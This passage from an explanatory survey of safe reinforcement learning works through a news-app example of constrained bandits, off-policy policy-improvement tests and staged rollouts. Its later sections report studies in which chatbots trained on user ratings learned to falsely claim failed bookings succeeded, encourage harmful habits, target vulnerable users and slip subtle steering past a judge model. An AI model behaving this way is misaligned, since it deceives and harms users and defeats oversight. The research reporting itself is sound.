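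Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe an extreme version called the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one action has an unlimited upside, the other has an unlimited downside, and the learner can only guess which is which. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, start from a set of actions that the learner knows to be safe, and state that learning without violations is impossible unless someone provides such a set.

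The safe action doesn't have to be a good one. An app could show a blank page, which would harm almost no one but wouldn't satisfy any users. In some products even a blank response isn't safe, since a chatbot that doesn't answer someone in a crisis may harm them.

A safe starting point may still not be enough. The news app can try health stories in 1% of sessions because its limit applies to the average over sessions, and the old ranking is far enough below the limit to offset the trials. Sridharan and Yoo require every action to meet the limit. If the news app had to keep each kind of article below 5%, it could never show a health story, because even a million sessions with the old ranking would provide no information about health stories. Sridharan and Yoo prove that when a learner can't find out enough about the other actions by taking safe ones, no safe algorithm can make its average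 regret shrink to zero.

The learner can make progress if what it learns from one action applies to others. Suppose harm rose in proportion to the amount of alarming language in a story. The app could then start with mildly worded stories and use the results to predict how harmful stronger wording would be without trying it. For linear constraints like this one, Sridharan and Yoo give an algorithm with no violations and regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, where the best earlier result was $T^{2/3}$.

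### Checking the assumptions against the news app

OptPess-LP depends on a known safe policy with positive slack, observed costs, a fixed environment, and a small number of states. The news app meets some of these conditions better than others.

**A known safe policy.** The team can know that the old ranking is safe only if someone has measured its harm as well as its clicks, even though it has served readers for years. If the team is sure that the ranking is within the limit but doesn't know by how much, it can follow Liu and colleagues' suggestion and run the ranking until the estimate of its harm is precise enough. This would take about 19 weeks for a ranking that harms 4% of readers.

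The method fails badly if the team is wrong about how much harm the old ranking does. In the variant of the app where the old ranking harms 8% of readers, suppose the team believes it harms only 4%. OptPess-LP will start exploring only when the ranking's pessimistic cost drops below 4.5%, which is extremely unlikely to happen because the estimate settles near 8% as data accumulates. The app would keep the old ranking indefinitely and harm about 3,000 more readers a week than the limit allows, even though the problem would be visible in its own records. The team would need a separate alarm to detect it.

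*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms that balance several rewards at once, such as satisfying readers and giving space to local news. If the team knows a strictly safe policy, then with high probability no policy used during learning breaks the limit, even if the safe policy's cost is unknown at the start. If it doesn't, the algorithm has to find one first, and the guarantee weakens to a constant bound on total violation. One version explores before anyone has decided how to weigh the rewards. If the editors later changed the weights, the app could compute a new safe policy from existing data, without further trials on readers.

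When a session has many steps, the system can also fall back on the safe policy partway through. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) analyses a learner that switches to a conservative policy once uncertainty about the effects of its actions makes it unsafe to continue. The learner has to switch early enough to stay safe afterwards. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) explains that, in physical systems, stopping right before an unsafe state isn't enough to avoid violations, because the policy has to remain safe indefinitely.

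**Positive slack.** If the old ranking harmed exactly 5% of readers, which is the limit, the team could run no trials and the regret bound would be infinite. The team could create slack by removing the riskiest articles from the old ranking before learning begins. Fewer readers would be satisfied at first, but a ranking with 3% harm would permit twice as many trials as one with 4%.

**Observed costs.** The algorithm needs to measure harm after every action, and those measurements must be correct on average. The example has assumed they are, but readers often can't report a harm or don't recognise it. If half of all harms went unrecorded, the app could harm 10% of its readers while every figure it computed stayed within the 5% limit.

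The harm from a single action must also have a known maximum. Liaw and Plaut point out that most zero-violation results rely on this maximum and on known slack, because the two determine how often the learner can experiment. The 1% share of health stories assumed that the worst outcome counts as one harm. If an article could cause a death, and the team counted a death as 1,000 ordinary harms, the permitted share would start at one session in 100,000, which is one trial a week. If the team thought no number of ordinary harms could equal a death, the app could never run a trial on this basis.

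Liaw and Plaut study a learner without such a maximum. It can either abstain, which is always safe, or follow an existing policy that works well in familiar situations but may be catastrophic elsewhere. They assume that similar situations have similar outcomes, so the learner acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones. Its average regret shrinks to zero as long as situations come from a fixed distribution. But the regret bound gets exponentially worse with the number of features that describe a situation, and if every situation is far from familiar, the best the learner can do is abstain every time.

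OptPess-LP suits problems with few states, because it keeps separate statistics for every state and solves a linear program that grows with their number. If the app described each reader by 20 yes-or-no facts, it would have about a million states. The factor $\sqrt{S^3}$ in the regret bound would then be about a billion, and most states would rarely recur.

Kitamura and colleagues remove the dependence on the number of states for problems with a linear structure, where $d$ features determine the rewards, the costs and the probability of each next state. (This $d$ is not the limit on harm.) In their bound, $\sqrt{d^5}$ replaces $\sqrt{S^3}$. With 20 features, $\sqrt{d^5}$ is about 1,800. Every episode still meets the limit with high probability, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states.

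The difficulty was deciding when to use the safe policy. If the algorithm stops using it too early, the pessimistic safe set may be empty, and if it stops too late, the run loses too much reward. Kitamura and colleagues use the safe policy only while the uncertainty about that policy's cost is large compared with its slack. In the one-step version of the problem, they prove that the number of such rounds grows only logarithmically with the length of the run.

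A recommender that reads articles with a large neural network doesn't have this linear structure. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) states that in deep reinforcement learning, which uses such networks, it is typically impossible to guarantee that the system never uses an unsafe policy during training. A team could apply OptPess-LP to a few broad choices, such as what share of sessions gets each kind of article, and let the network choose individual articles. OptPess-LP's guarantee would then hold only if the harm rate of each kind of article stayed the same while the network learned.

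### When harm rates change

News changes daily, so a fixed environment is the least realistic assumption for this app. OptPess-LP averages over all its past data, which makes it slow to notice a change. Suppose the app has shown local reporting a million times, with 3% harm, and then an election campaign raises the rate to 8%. If the app showed nothing else, OptPess-LP's pessimistic estimate would take about 295,000 more sessions, or three weeks, to pass the 5% limit. In that time, the app would harm nearly 9,000 more readers than the limit allows.

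Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, study rewards and costs whose averages can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. They measure the change by a number $C$. To calculate it for costs, one finds the fixed set of average costs that best fits the whole run and adds up how far the true averages are from it in each episode. The same calculation gives a number for rewards, and $C$ is the larger of the two. Both the regret and the positive-part sum of violations are then at most of order

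$$\sqrt{T}+C$$

over $T$ episodes. The second term can easily dominate. The app has 5.2 million sessions a year, and the square root of that is about 2,300. If the harm rate of one kind of article rose by a single percentage point halfway through the year and stayed there, $C$ would be 26,000. A rise of ten points that lasted only a week would add about 10,000.

The algorithm behind this bound widens its margins in proportion to $C$. A team rarely knows $C$ in advance, so Stradi and colleagues also give a version that runs several copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess of $C$, and learns which copy to follow. Its bound is of the same order, and improves on earlier work on changing constraints, which bounded only the plain sum. But both versions use optimistic cost estimates, so they can exceed the limit during learning even if nothing changes.

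In the worst case, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound is useless. Stradi and colleagues trace this to an impossibility result from 2009. If an adversary chooses the constraints, no algorithm can make both average regret and average violation shrink to zero when regret is measured against the best fixed policy that meets the limit on average over the whole run. That policy may take risks early because later conditions turn out to be safe. The learner has to choose whether to take the same risks before it has observed those conditions.

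Nobody can guarantee zero violation under such changes without further knowledge, because a safe policy may become unsafe. If the election campaign makes the old ranking harmful too, the app is in the same position as the learner with two untried articles. To keep the guarantee, the team would need a fallback that stays safe whatever happens in the news, or a reliable limit on how fast harm rates can rise. With such a limit, it could discard old data and widen its margins in time, but it would explore less.

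## Safe policy improvement

A team can also keep the old policy in service while it trains a candidate on some of that policy's logged sessions and tests it on others. In this approach, called *safe policy improvement*, the team releases the candidate only if the data show, with a stated confidence, that it is no worse than the old policy. OptPess-LP and the conservative bandits set the amount of exploration while readers are using the app, whereas here the team decides whether to release the new policy before any reader is exposed to it.

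### Estimating a new policy from an old log

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how a policy would perform from data gathered under a different one. The usual technique is *importance weighting*. Suppose the news app has been choosing at random between two articles, showing A in 90% of sessions and B in 10%, and a candidate policy would show A in 10% and B in 90%. The log has too few sessions with B and too many with A to represent the candidate, so each session with B gets a weight of $0.9/0.1=9$ and each session with A gets a weight of $0.1/0.9=1/9$.

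If 450 of 900 readers were satisfied with A and 55 of 100 with B, the estimate for the candidate is

$$\frac{450\times\tfrac{1}{9}+55\times 9}{1000}=0.545 ,$$

which is what a policy would earn by showing B, at 55%, in nine sessions out of ten and A, at 50%, in the rest. In general, with $\pi_0$ for the policy that produced the log, $\pi$ for the candidate, and $R_i$ for the reward in session $i$, the estimate is

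$$\hat{\rho}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iR_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)} .$$

The estimate is right on average if the app recorded the probability of each choice and nothing outside the record influenced both the choice and the outcome. Rawat cautions that calling data "off-policy" does not make these assumptions true. If editors had manually promoted B on days when its subject was in the news, B would look more popular than it is on an ordinary day, and weighting would magnify the error.

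### The margin of error

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a particular log. A cautious team therefore subtracts a margin and looks at the *lower confidence bound*. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin. For $n$ independent values between 0 and $b$, the true mean is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no lower than

$$\text{observed average}-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

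With rewards between 0 and 1, $b$ is the largest weight. The table gives the number of logged sessions needed to reduce the margin to 0.05 at 95% confidence.

| Share of B under the candidate | Largest weight | Logged sessions needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 1 | 600 | 1 hour |
| 20% | 2 | 2,400 | 4 hours |
| 50% | 5 | 15,000 | 1 day |
| 90% | 9 | 48,500 | 3.4 days |

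The number of sessions needed grows with the square of the largest weight, so the team can certify with relatively few sessions that a small change is not much worse than the current policy. To prove an improvement, however, the team needs a margin smaller than the gain. Showing B in 20% of sessions would improve satisfaction by half a percentage point, and showing it in 90% would improve it by four points. Even if the team applies Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two policies, it needs about 74,000 sessions to prove either improvement.

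### Accepting the candidate or keeping the old policy

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned the lower bound into a rule for releasing policies:

1. The team chooses a floor on performance, such as the old policy's average reward, and an acceptable chance of error $\delta$.
2. It splits the log, with a fifth of the data for training and the rest for testing.
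3. It searches the training data for one candidate that looks good and seems likely to pass the test.
4. It computes the candidate's lower confidence bound from the test data.
5. If the bound is at or above the floor, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays.

The split matters because a search over many policies will find some that look good by luck. If the algorithm tested two candidates on the same data and accepted either, its chance of error could be as high as $2\delta$. With the test data kept out of the search, the algorithm tests only one candidate on it.

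The guarantee is that the procedure accepts a policy below the floor with probability at most $\delta$. The share of released policies that are below the floor can be much higher than $\delta$. For example, if a team sets $\delta = 0.05$ and tests 100 candidates in separate trials, and 95 of them are bad, about five bad ones could pass. Even if all five good candidates also passed, about half of the released policies would then be bad.

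Hoeffding's inequality needs too much data to be practical for long sequences of decisions, because the weights of the individual decisions multiply. In the version of the app with ten articles per session, doubling the probability of each article could give a session a weight of $2^{10}=1{,}024$. A margin of 0.05 would then require about 630 million sessions, or 120 years of traffic.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh developed a tighter bound in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). It uses the observed variance of the weighted rewards and caps the largest ones. Capping can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The method chooses the cap using a small part of the data, which it leaves out when computing the bound. They tested it on a standard simulated task in which a car has to climb a hill. The weighted reward of a sequence could in theory reach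 about 2.5 billion, but the largest in 100,000 sequences was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million, and the new method gave 0.154.

They then used data from a Fortune 50 company's website to train a simulator of visitors who see a series of 20 advertisements. At each step the policy chose between two classes of advertisement using 31 numbers describing the visitor. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the candidate 0.086, about 12% more. With 2 million logged sequences from the old policy, the 95% lower bound for the candidate reached 0.077, just above the old policy's true value. With 5 million it was 0.0803, while Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22.

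A site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that much data fairly quickly, but the news app would need 20 weeks for 2 million sessions. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* also tests two approximate bounds that need less data. One assumes that the average of the weighted rewards follows a bell curve. The other, the bootstrap, estimates the spread of that average by resampling the data. In some of the paper's tests, the bootstrap certified improvements with as few as 50 sequences.

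They call these versions "semi-safe" because the true error rate could exceed $\delta$. On the car task, fewer than 0.6% of the results were wrong, well under the permitted 5%. The marketing simulator produced no errors, but ten runs are too few to confirm an error rate of 5%. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) also gives up strict guarantees for bounds that need less data, and it estimates performance with a learned model of the environment.

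### Copying the old policy where data are thin

A test of a whole policy may reject a candidate that is much better for most readers but too risky for one rare type. *SPIBB*, the method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017), instead restricts individual actions in each state. It counts how often the log contains each action in each state. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy must choose that action with the same probability as the old one. Elsewhere the algorithm is free to optimise.

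Suppose that the app has 1,000 logged sessions with one type of reader and four kinds of article, and the threshold is 100.

| Article | Share under old policy | Logged sessions | Satisfied in log | Share under SPIBB | Share under relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 50% | 500 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Local | 42% | 420 | 55% | 92% | 95% |
| Health | 5% | 50 | 64% | 5% | 5% |
| Celebrity | 3% | 30 | 40% | 3% | 0% |

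Based on 50 sessions, an ordinary learner would show this type of reader only health stories. SPIBB keeps health stories at 5% and gives local reporting the entire share that articles with enough data had. It also keeps showing celebrity stories, which look bad but have too little data. The relaxed version can show an article with too little data less often than before, but never more often. It therefore drops the celebrity stories, but it loses the formal guarantee.

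Laroche and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated grid with 25 positions and compared them with other methods. They repeated the procedure 100,000 times with new data and measured average performance over all runs and over the worst 1%. Ordinary learning from the log beat the old policy on average but quite often produced a catastrophic policy, even from large logs. The old policy had taken some actions so rarely that the log contained only one or two examples, and a lucky outcome could make such an action look excellent. The relaxed version of SPIBB stayed above the old policy even in its worst runs and did better than the version with the guarantee.

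The guarantee explains little of this success. The theory's starting formula would require about 8 million observations of every action in every position to limit the loss on the grid to 0.1 with 95% confidence, but the experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20. The evidence for SPIBB at practical thresholds is therefore experimental. This evidence is fairly broad, since Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB on random problems and on a simulated helicopter controlled by a neural network. In the helicopter task, ordinary learning made the old policy worse on average, while SPIBB improved it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the hard threshold with a gradual one and reports better safety and average performance.

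SPIBB is less useful when the old policy is poor. On random problems with a poor old policy, ordinary learning was safe and performed better on average, because almost any change was an improvement. SPIBB was too cautious until it had more logged data.

### Putting the limit on harm into the test

A test of reward alone, like a conservative bandit's floor, would let the health stories through. *Seldonian algorithms* let a team add its own limits to the test. Philip Thomas and five co-authors introduced them in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), and took the name from a character in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The team writes each limit as a function $g_j$ that is positive when a policy breaks it, and chooses a confidence level for each. The algorithm must then satisfy

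$$\Pr\big(g_j(\pi)\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta_j\qquad\text{for every limit } j ,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy it returns and the probability is over the data it happens to receive. For the news app, $g$ would be the harm rate minus 0.05. As in the accept-or-keep rule, the algorithm searches one part of the data, tests on the other, and may return no solution. The paper's examples include predicting students' grades without favouring one gender and setting insulin doses for simulated patients.

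Suppose A in the earlier example is the old ranking, which harms 4% of readers, and B is local reporting, which harms 3%. A candidate that shows B in 20% of sessions harms 3.8%, and the team wants to be 95% confident that this is below 5%. The team would need about 42,000 sessions with Hoeffding's inequality, but about 4,400 with a bound that uses the variance, because harm is rare and the weighted values therefore vary little. To get the same assurance for a group that makes up a tenth of the readers and has the same harm rates, the team would need ten times as many sessions overall.

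Importance weighting can underestimate harm. If the candidate policy would take an action that never appears in the log, that action adds nothing to the estimate. This error is cautious for reward, and Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound still holds, but for harm it can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose the log comes only from the old ranking, and the candidate would show health stories in half of all sessions. The weighted estimate of its harm rate is 2%, well within the limit, but the true rate is 8.5%. Capping large values also makes harm look smaller than it is.

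The team can avoid both errors by treating "not harmed" as the reward and requiring it to be at least 95%. The estimate for this candidate would then be 48%, and the test would reject it.

Rejection is the right result, but the app still can't learn about health stories from a log that doesn't include them, so some readers have to see them first. In the Hoeffding example, B appeared in about 4,850 of the 48,500 logged sessions. If B had been the health stories, it would have harmed about 630 readers by then. The test could stop the app from showing B more widely, but only with evidence from readers it had already harmed.

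### Safe learning to rank

Off-policy evaluation is harder for news apps and search engines because they usually show a list. There are more than 60 billion billion ways to rank ten articles out of a hundred, so the log will almost never contain the list that a candidate policy would show.

*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) presents SEA, an algorithm that decides when to release a new policy to users. SEA trains the new policy on the current policy's log and computes confidence bounds on the performance of both. It releases the new policy when that policy's lower bound reaches the current policy's upper bound. The new policy then serves users, so the log begins to include rankings that the old policy would never have shown.

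In simulations with nearly random clicks, SEA never released a new ranking on two of three search datasets, although an ordinary online learner improved on both. On the third, the online learner did worse than the original ranking, and SEA correctly kept the original. Jagerman and colleagues also tested a version that compares the two estimated averages without confidence bounds, to represent the common industry practice of releasing a policy after a successful test on held-out data. This version never did worse than the original ranking in their settings, and it often improved faster than SEA. Their experiments therefore don't show that the bounds prevented any bad releases, although the bounds might do so on other data.

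SEA chooses between finished policies. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, build the caution into training. They weight each article by its *exposure*, the probability that the reader looks at it, which avoids weighting entire lists. If readers look at the fifth position only a fifth of the time, a click there counts five times. The method then maximises

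$$\hat{U}(\pi)-\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}\Big(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\Big)\,d_2(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)} ,$$

where $\hat{U}$ is the estimated number of clicks, $N$ is the number of logged sessions, $Z$ is the number of positions a reader looks at on average, and $d_2$ measures how differently the new and old policies spread exposure over the articles. With little data the penalty is large and keeps the new ranking close to the old one. As the log grows, the penalty fades.

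With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true number of clicks is no lower than this expression. But reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% makes the penalty about seven times as large, whereas Hoeffding's margin would grow by only about 50%. The guarantee also assumes that the chance of a reader looking at an article depends only on its position. Readers who trust the app may click the top article even if it is irrelevant to them, which breaks the assumption.

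In *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024) extended the penalty to cover this kind of trust. They found that the extended method could still become unsafe when simulated users behaved in ways it did not allow for. Their alternative, *proximal ranking policy optimization*, removes any reward for ranking an article much higher than a trusted ranking does. It needs no assumptions about how people click, and in their experiments it prevented any notable loss even when the clicks were as misleading as possible. The 2025 thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* brings these two lines of work together.

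Safe policy improvement protects the quality of a ranking by keeping it close to one the team already trusts, so it still permits a limited loss of quality. An alarming story that moves up two places may harm many more readers while the quality score hardly changes.

### Repeated releases

An app that learns from its users will release new policies repeatedly, and each test is another chance to accept a bad one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the chance of at least one error over any number of rounds was at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017) corrected this to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. At $\delta=5\%$, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, or 20 days of nightly releases.

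A team that plans for this can correct it with little extra traffic. To keep the total chance of error at 5% over a year of nightly releases, it would set $\delta$ to 0.05 divided by 365. The candidate that doubles the share of B would then need about 7,100 sessions (half a day of traffic) for a margin of 0.05, instead of 2,400.

Each test should also use data that had no influence on the candidate. This is hard to sustain, because a team that discards its test data after every release can test only on the latest batch. Thomas and colleagues recommend reusing old data anyway because they expect the larger sample to help more than the reuse hurts, but their proof doesn't cover reuse. SEA computes its bounds from the same log it learned from. At $\delta=5\%$, its theorem gives a 90% guarantee for any single moment, but not for a whole run in which SEA checks after every session.

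Setting the performance floor relative to the previous release can do more damage than chance errors in testing. If each release may lower the share of satisfied readers by up to 0.05, ten releases could take it from half to zero, even if every test is correct. Comparing every candidate with the same fixed floor prevents this.

### When readers change

A test on past data predicts the future only if the future resembles the past. Thomas and colleagues assume that it does, and warn that their guarantees are only approximate when it doesn't. They mention that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day because users change. Gazi and colleagues add that the people in a new deployment may differ from those in the last one, even when the team has extensive earlier data.

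This makes it hard to choose how much of the log to use. If the news app needs 20 weeks of data to certify a candidate, the oldest sessions may come from before an election or an epidemic. If it uses only last week's data, the margin may be too wide to certify any candidate.

The candidate policy can also change how readers respond. The log records how readers respond to B when they see it in one session out of ten. Under the candidate, they would see it in nine out of ten and might tire of it within days. Importance weighting multiplies the old reactions by nine, so it cannot account for boredom or for fear that builds with each alarming story. More data from the same log would narrow the estimate's margin of error without correcting this bias.

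### Staged rollouts and A/B tests

Only a trial on real users can show how people react to the candidate policy. In an A/B test against the old policy, readers are assigned to the two groups at random and both groups are observed during the same week, so a difference between them is not due to the news or to hidden reasons for showing one article rather than another. If boredom or fear can build up over time, the team has to randomize by reader rather than by session, so that each person keeps getting the same policy.

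A trial also needs far less data, because every weight is 1. About 600 sessions under the candidate give the same margin of 0.05 as 48,500 logged ones. But the trial exposes readers to a policy that nobody has tested on people. If B were the health stories, those 600 sessions would harm about 73 readers, and the limit allows only 30.

In a *staged rollout*, the team releases the candidate policy to perhaps 1% of users, then 5%, then 25%, and withdraws it if the figures look bad. This limits how many people a bad policy can reach before someone notices. The early users may not represent the rest unless the team picks them at random. People who volunteer for a trial version, for example, may be more forgiving of a bad article or quicker to recognise one.

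Log tests can be combined with staged releases. Suppose the app is to raise B from 10% of sessions to 80%. Certifying that change in one step would take about 38,000 logged sessions. If the app instead moves to 20%, then 40%, then 80%, the largest weight is 2 at every step, and the three tests would take about 9,800 sessions in total, even with the permitted chance of error divided among them. The app has to collect fresh data at each step, so some readers use the intermediate policies, but each policy passes a test before release.

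Thomas and colleagues also found that repeated small updates did better than a single update on the car task. With 200 sequences, a single update with the less strict bounds reached about 0.6 of the maximum score, while repeated small updates reached between 0.7 and 0.86. The later data came from better policies, so it gave more precise estimates of even better policies.

Small release stages are poor at detecting rare harms. If a candidate policy causes serious harm in one session out of 10,000 and the app has 100,000 sessions a week, a one-week stage at 1% of traffic has about a 90% chance of showing no cases. After a full release, the policy would cause about ten a week. A one-week stage would also miss any harm that takes longer than a week to appear.

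## Harms that user feedback does not show

OptPess-LP, the penalty method and the release tests all need a measurement of harm. So far, the news app example has assumed that the app can observe every harm. A real app observes clicks, ratings, complaints and return visits, and its team has to infer harm from those. Most sessions produce no explicit feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot attached a "Love" reaction to about 0.1% of messages. If a team counts silence as "no harm", it misses every harm that users don't report.

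### Why harmed users don't complain

Sometimes the user can't see the failure. If a chatbot claims to have booked a flight when the booking system returned an error, the customer has no reason to complain until they get to the airport. People also miss errors in answers they can read in full. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), recruited experts judged a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks that a program could mark. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them that its wrong answers were right.

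In other cases the harm comes after the rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this in a simulated shop, where a chatbot advised customers, played by a larger language model, on three products whose details only the chatbot could see. The true value of a conversation was −1 if the customer bought something that lacked a required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and at most 1 if they bought something suitable, with cheaper choices scoring higher. When the chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the true value fell below zero, meaning the customers would have done better to buy nothing. One trained chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did.

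Some users like responses that harm them. A person trying to stop gambling may prefer a chatbot that tells them a big win is close, and would give it a good rating even if they knew the real odds of winning. A team that measured harm by low ratings would then count the most harmful conversations as the least harmful.

Users can also be polite when a model fails. In another simulated shop, described in *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a customer asked for a pair of loafers and the model bought nothing. The customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. A program that scored customers' reactions gave this reaction the top score.

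### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns from such feedback. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. The users were simulated by other language models, so the experiment involved no real people. Each round of training had four steps:

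1. The current chatbot replied to simulated users, whose situations a language model had written in advance.
2. A language model in the role of the user rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. An update called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

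KTO suits user feedback because it needs only a good or bad label for each reply, while many other methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message. The next round used the updated chatbot, so the process resembled learning from live users in slow rounds, but with simulated users.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A wish to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling, drug use or violence | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
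| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, when the booking tool always fails | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had failed, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Uncertainty about trying something risky, such as smoking or skipping medication | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

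The original model flattered users' political views and sometimes gave poor advice, but otherwise behaved well. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, over three times as many as the Llama model, also became more harmful under the same training.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool never worked, and users who took a risk in the advice setting had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The results show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it would do so in a product.

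In these runs every user rewarded harmful replies. That is least plausible for therapy, since many people would prefer honest advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful replies. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify the vulnerable users because their background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

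The chatbot could learn to identify vulnerable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a version where half of the users were vulnerable, the notes differed only in whether the person liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to use the colour to tell who was vulnerable. In another version, the starting information was identical for all users, so the chatbot had to identify the vulnerable ones from the conversation. It did this less accurately, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

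If 2% of users are vulnerable, a 5% limit on average harm would allow the chatbot to harm all of the vulnerable users. Standard tests of the finished model would also miss this targeting of vulnerable users. Scores on public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often didn't change after training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched the original model's.

### Adding safety data and model judges

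One of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix in examples from public safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so a team that relied on those scores would have believed the problem was under control.

The other remedy used a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions the researchers tried was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge's input included the error message, and its instructions explicitly described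 hiding errors from the user as deception.

In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed subtle steering, so harmful conversations remained in the training data. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline ones that the judge had allowed. A cost model trained on annotators' labels could fail in either of these ways.

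### Feedback from real users

Han and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and real feedback. They trained a scoring model on a million messages from Meta's chatbot to predict which replies would get a Love reaction. They trained new versions of the chatbot to score well on predicted Love, helpfulness and safety together. Because the training used stored prompts, users saw only the finished versions, in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

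The version with the most weight on Love reactions received 28% more of them than the version with none, a rise from about 0.10% to 0.128% of messages. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also dropped. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and it sometimes ended a conversation when the user had just said hello. Users often send a Love reaction as they leave, so goodbyes had come to predict Love reactions. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more Love reactions than the version with none, and its helpfulness score fell by only 4%, without the repeated goodbyes.

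An unwanted goodbye does little harm, but the study's other results matter more for limiting harm. The scoring model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores, because users rarely reward a refusal. Filtering the training data for safety improved this only marginally. The scoring model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. The largest gains in Love reactions came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A warmer tone there might comfort people or make them more dependent, and Han and colleagues did not measure which it did.

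Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm more directly by using a language model to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. They searched for signs that Claude could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depended on their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

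In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, the share of thumbs-up was higher than average for interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of these effects. It was also above average when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the chatbot. It was well below average when people had acted on the chatbot's suggestions in ways that didn't fit their values, and many of those people expressed regret. The ratings therefore seem to have reflected harm mainly when users recognised it.

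The study is observational. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite these problems. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the rate of problematic replies. Such a model would therefore encourage these replies less than raw ratings would, but it did not reliably discourage them.

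The two studies support two steps in Williams and colleagues' explanation: real ratings can favour conversations that put users at risk, and a model trained on real reactions can learn to exploit those reactions. Neither study shows a chatbot learning to single out vulnerable people among real users.

### Learning from thanks

Kongsilp's single-author preprint followed the effects of feedback for longer, in 127 simulated runs of up to a year. A small language model worked for simulated users by day and was trained at night to imitate the attempts that a judge had accepted. In the shop, it was also trained to prefer a successful second try to the failed first one. This is supervised and preference training rather than reinforcement learning, but it follows the same cycle of serving users and updating on their reactions.

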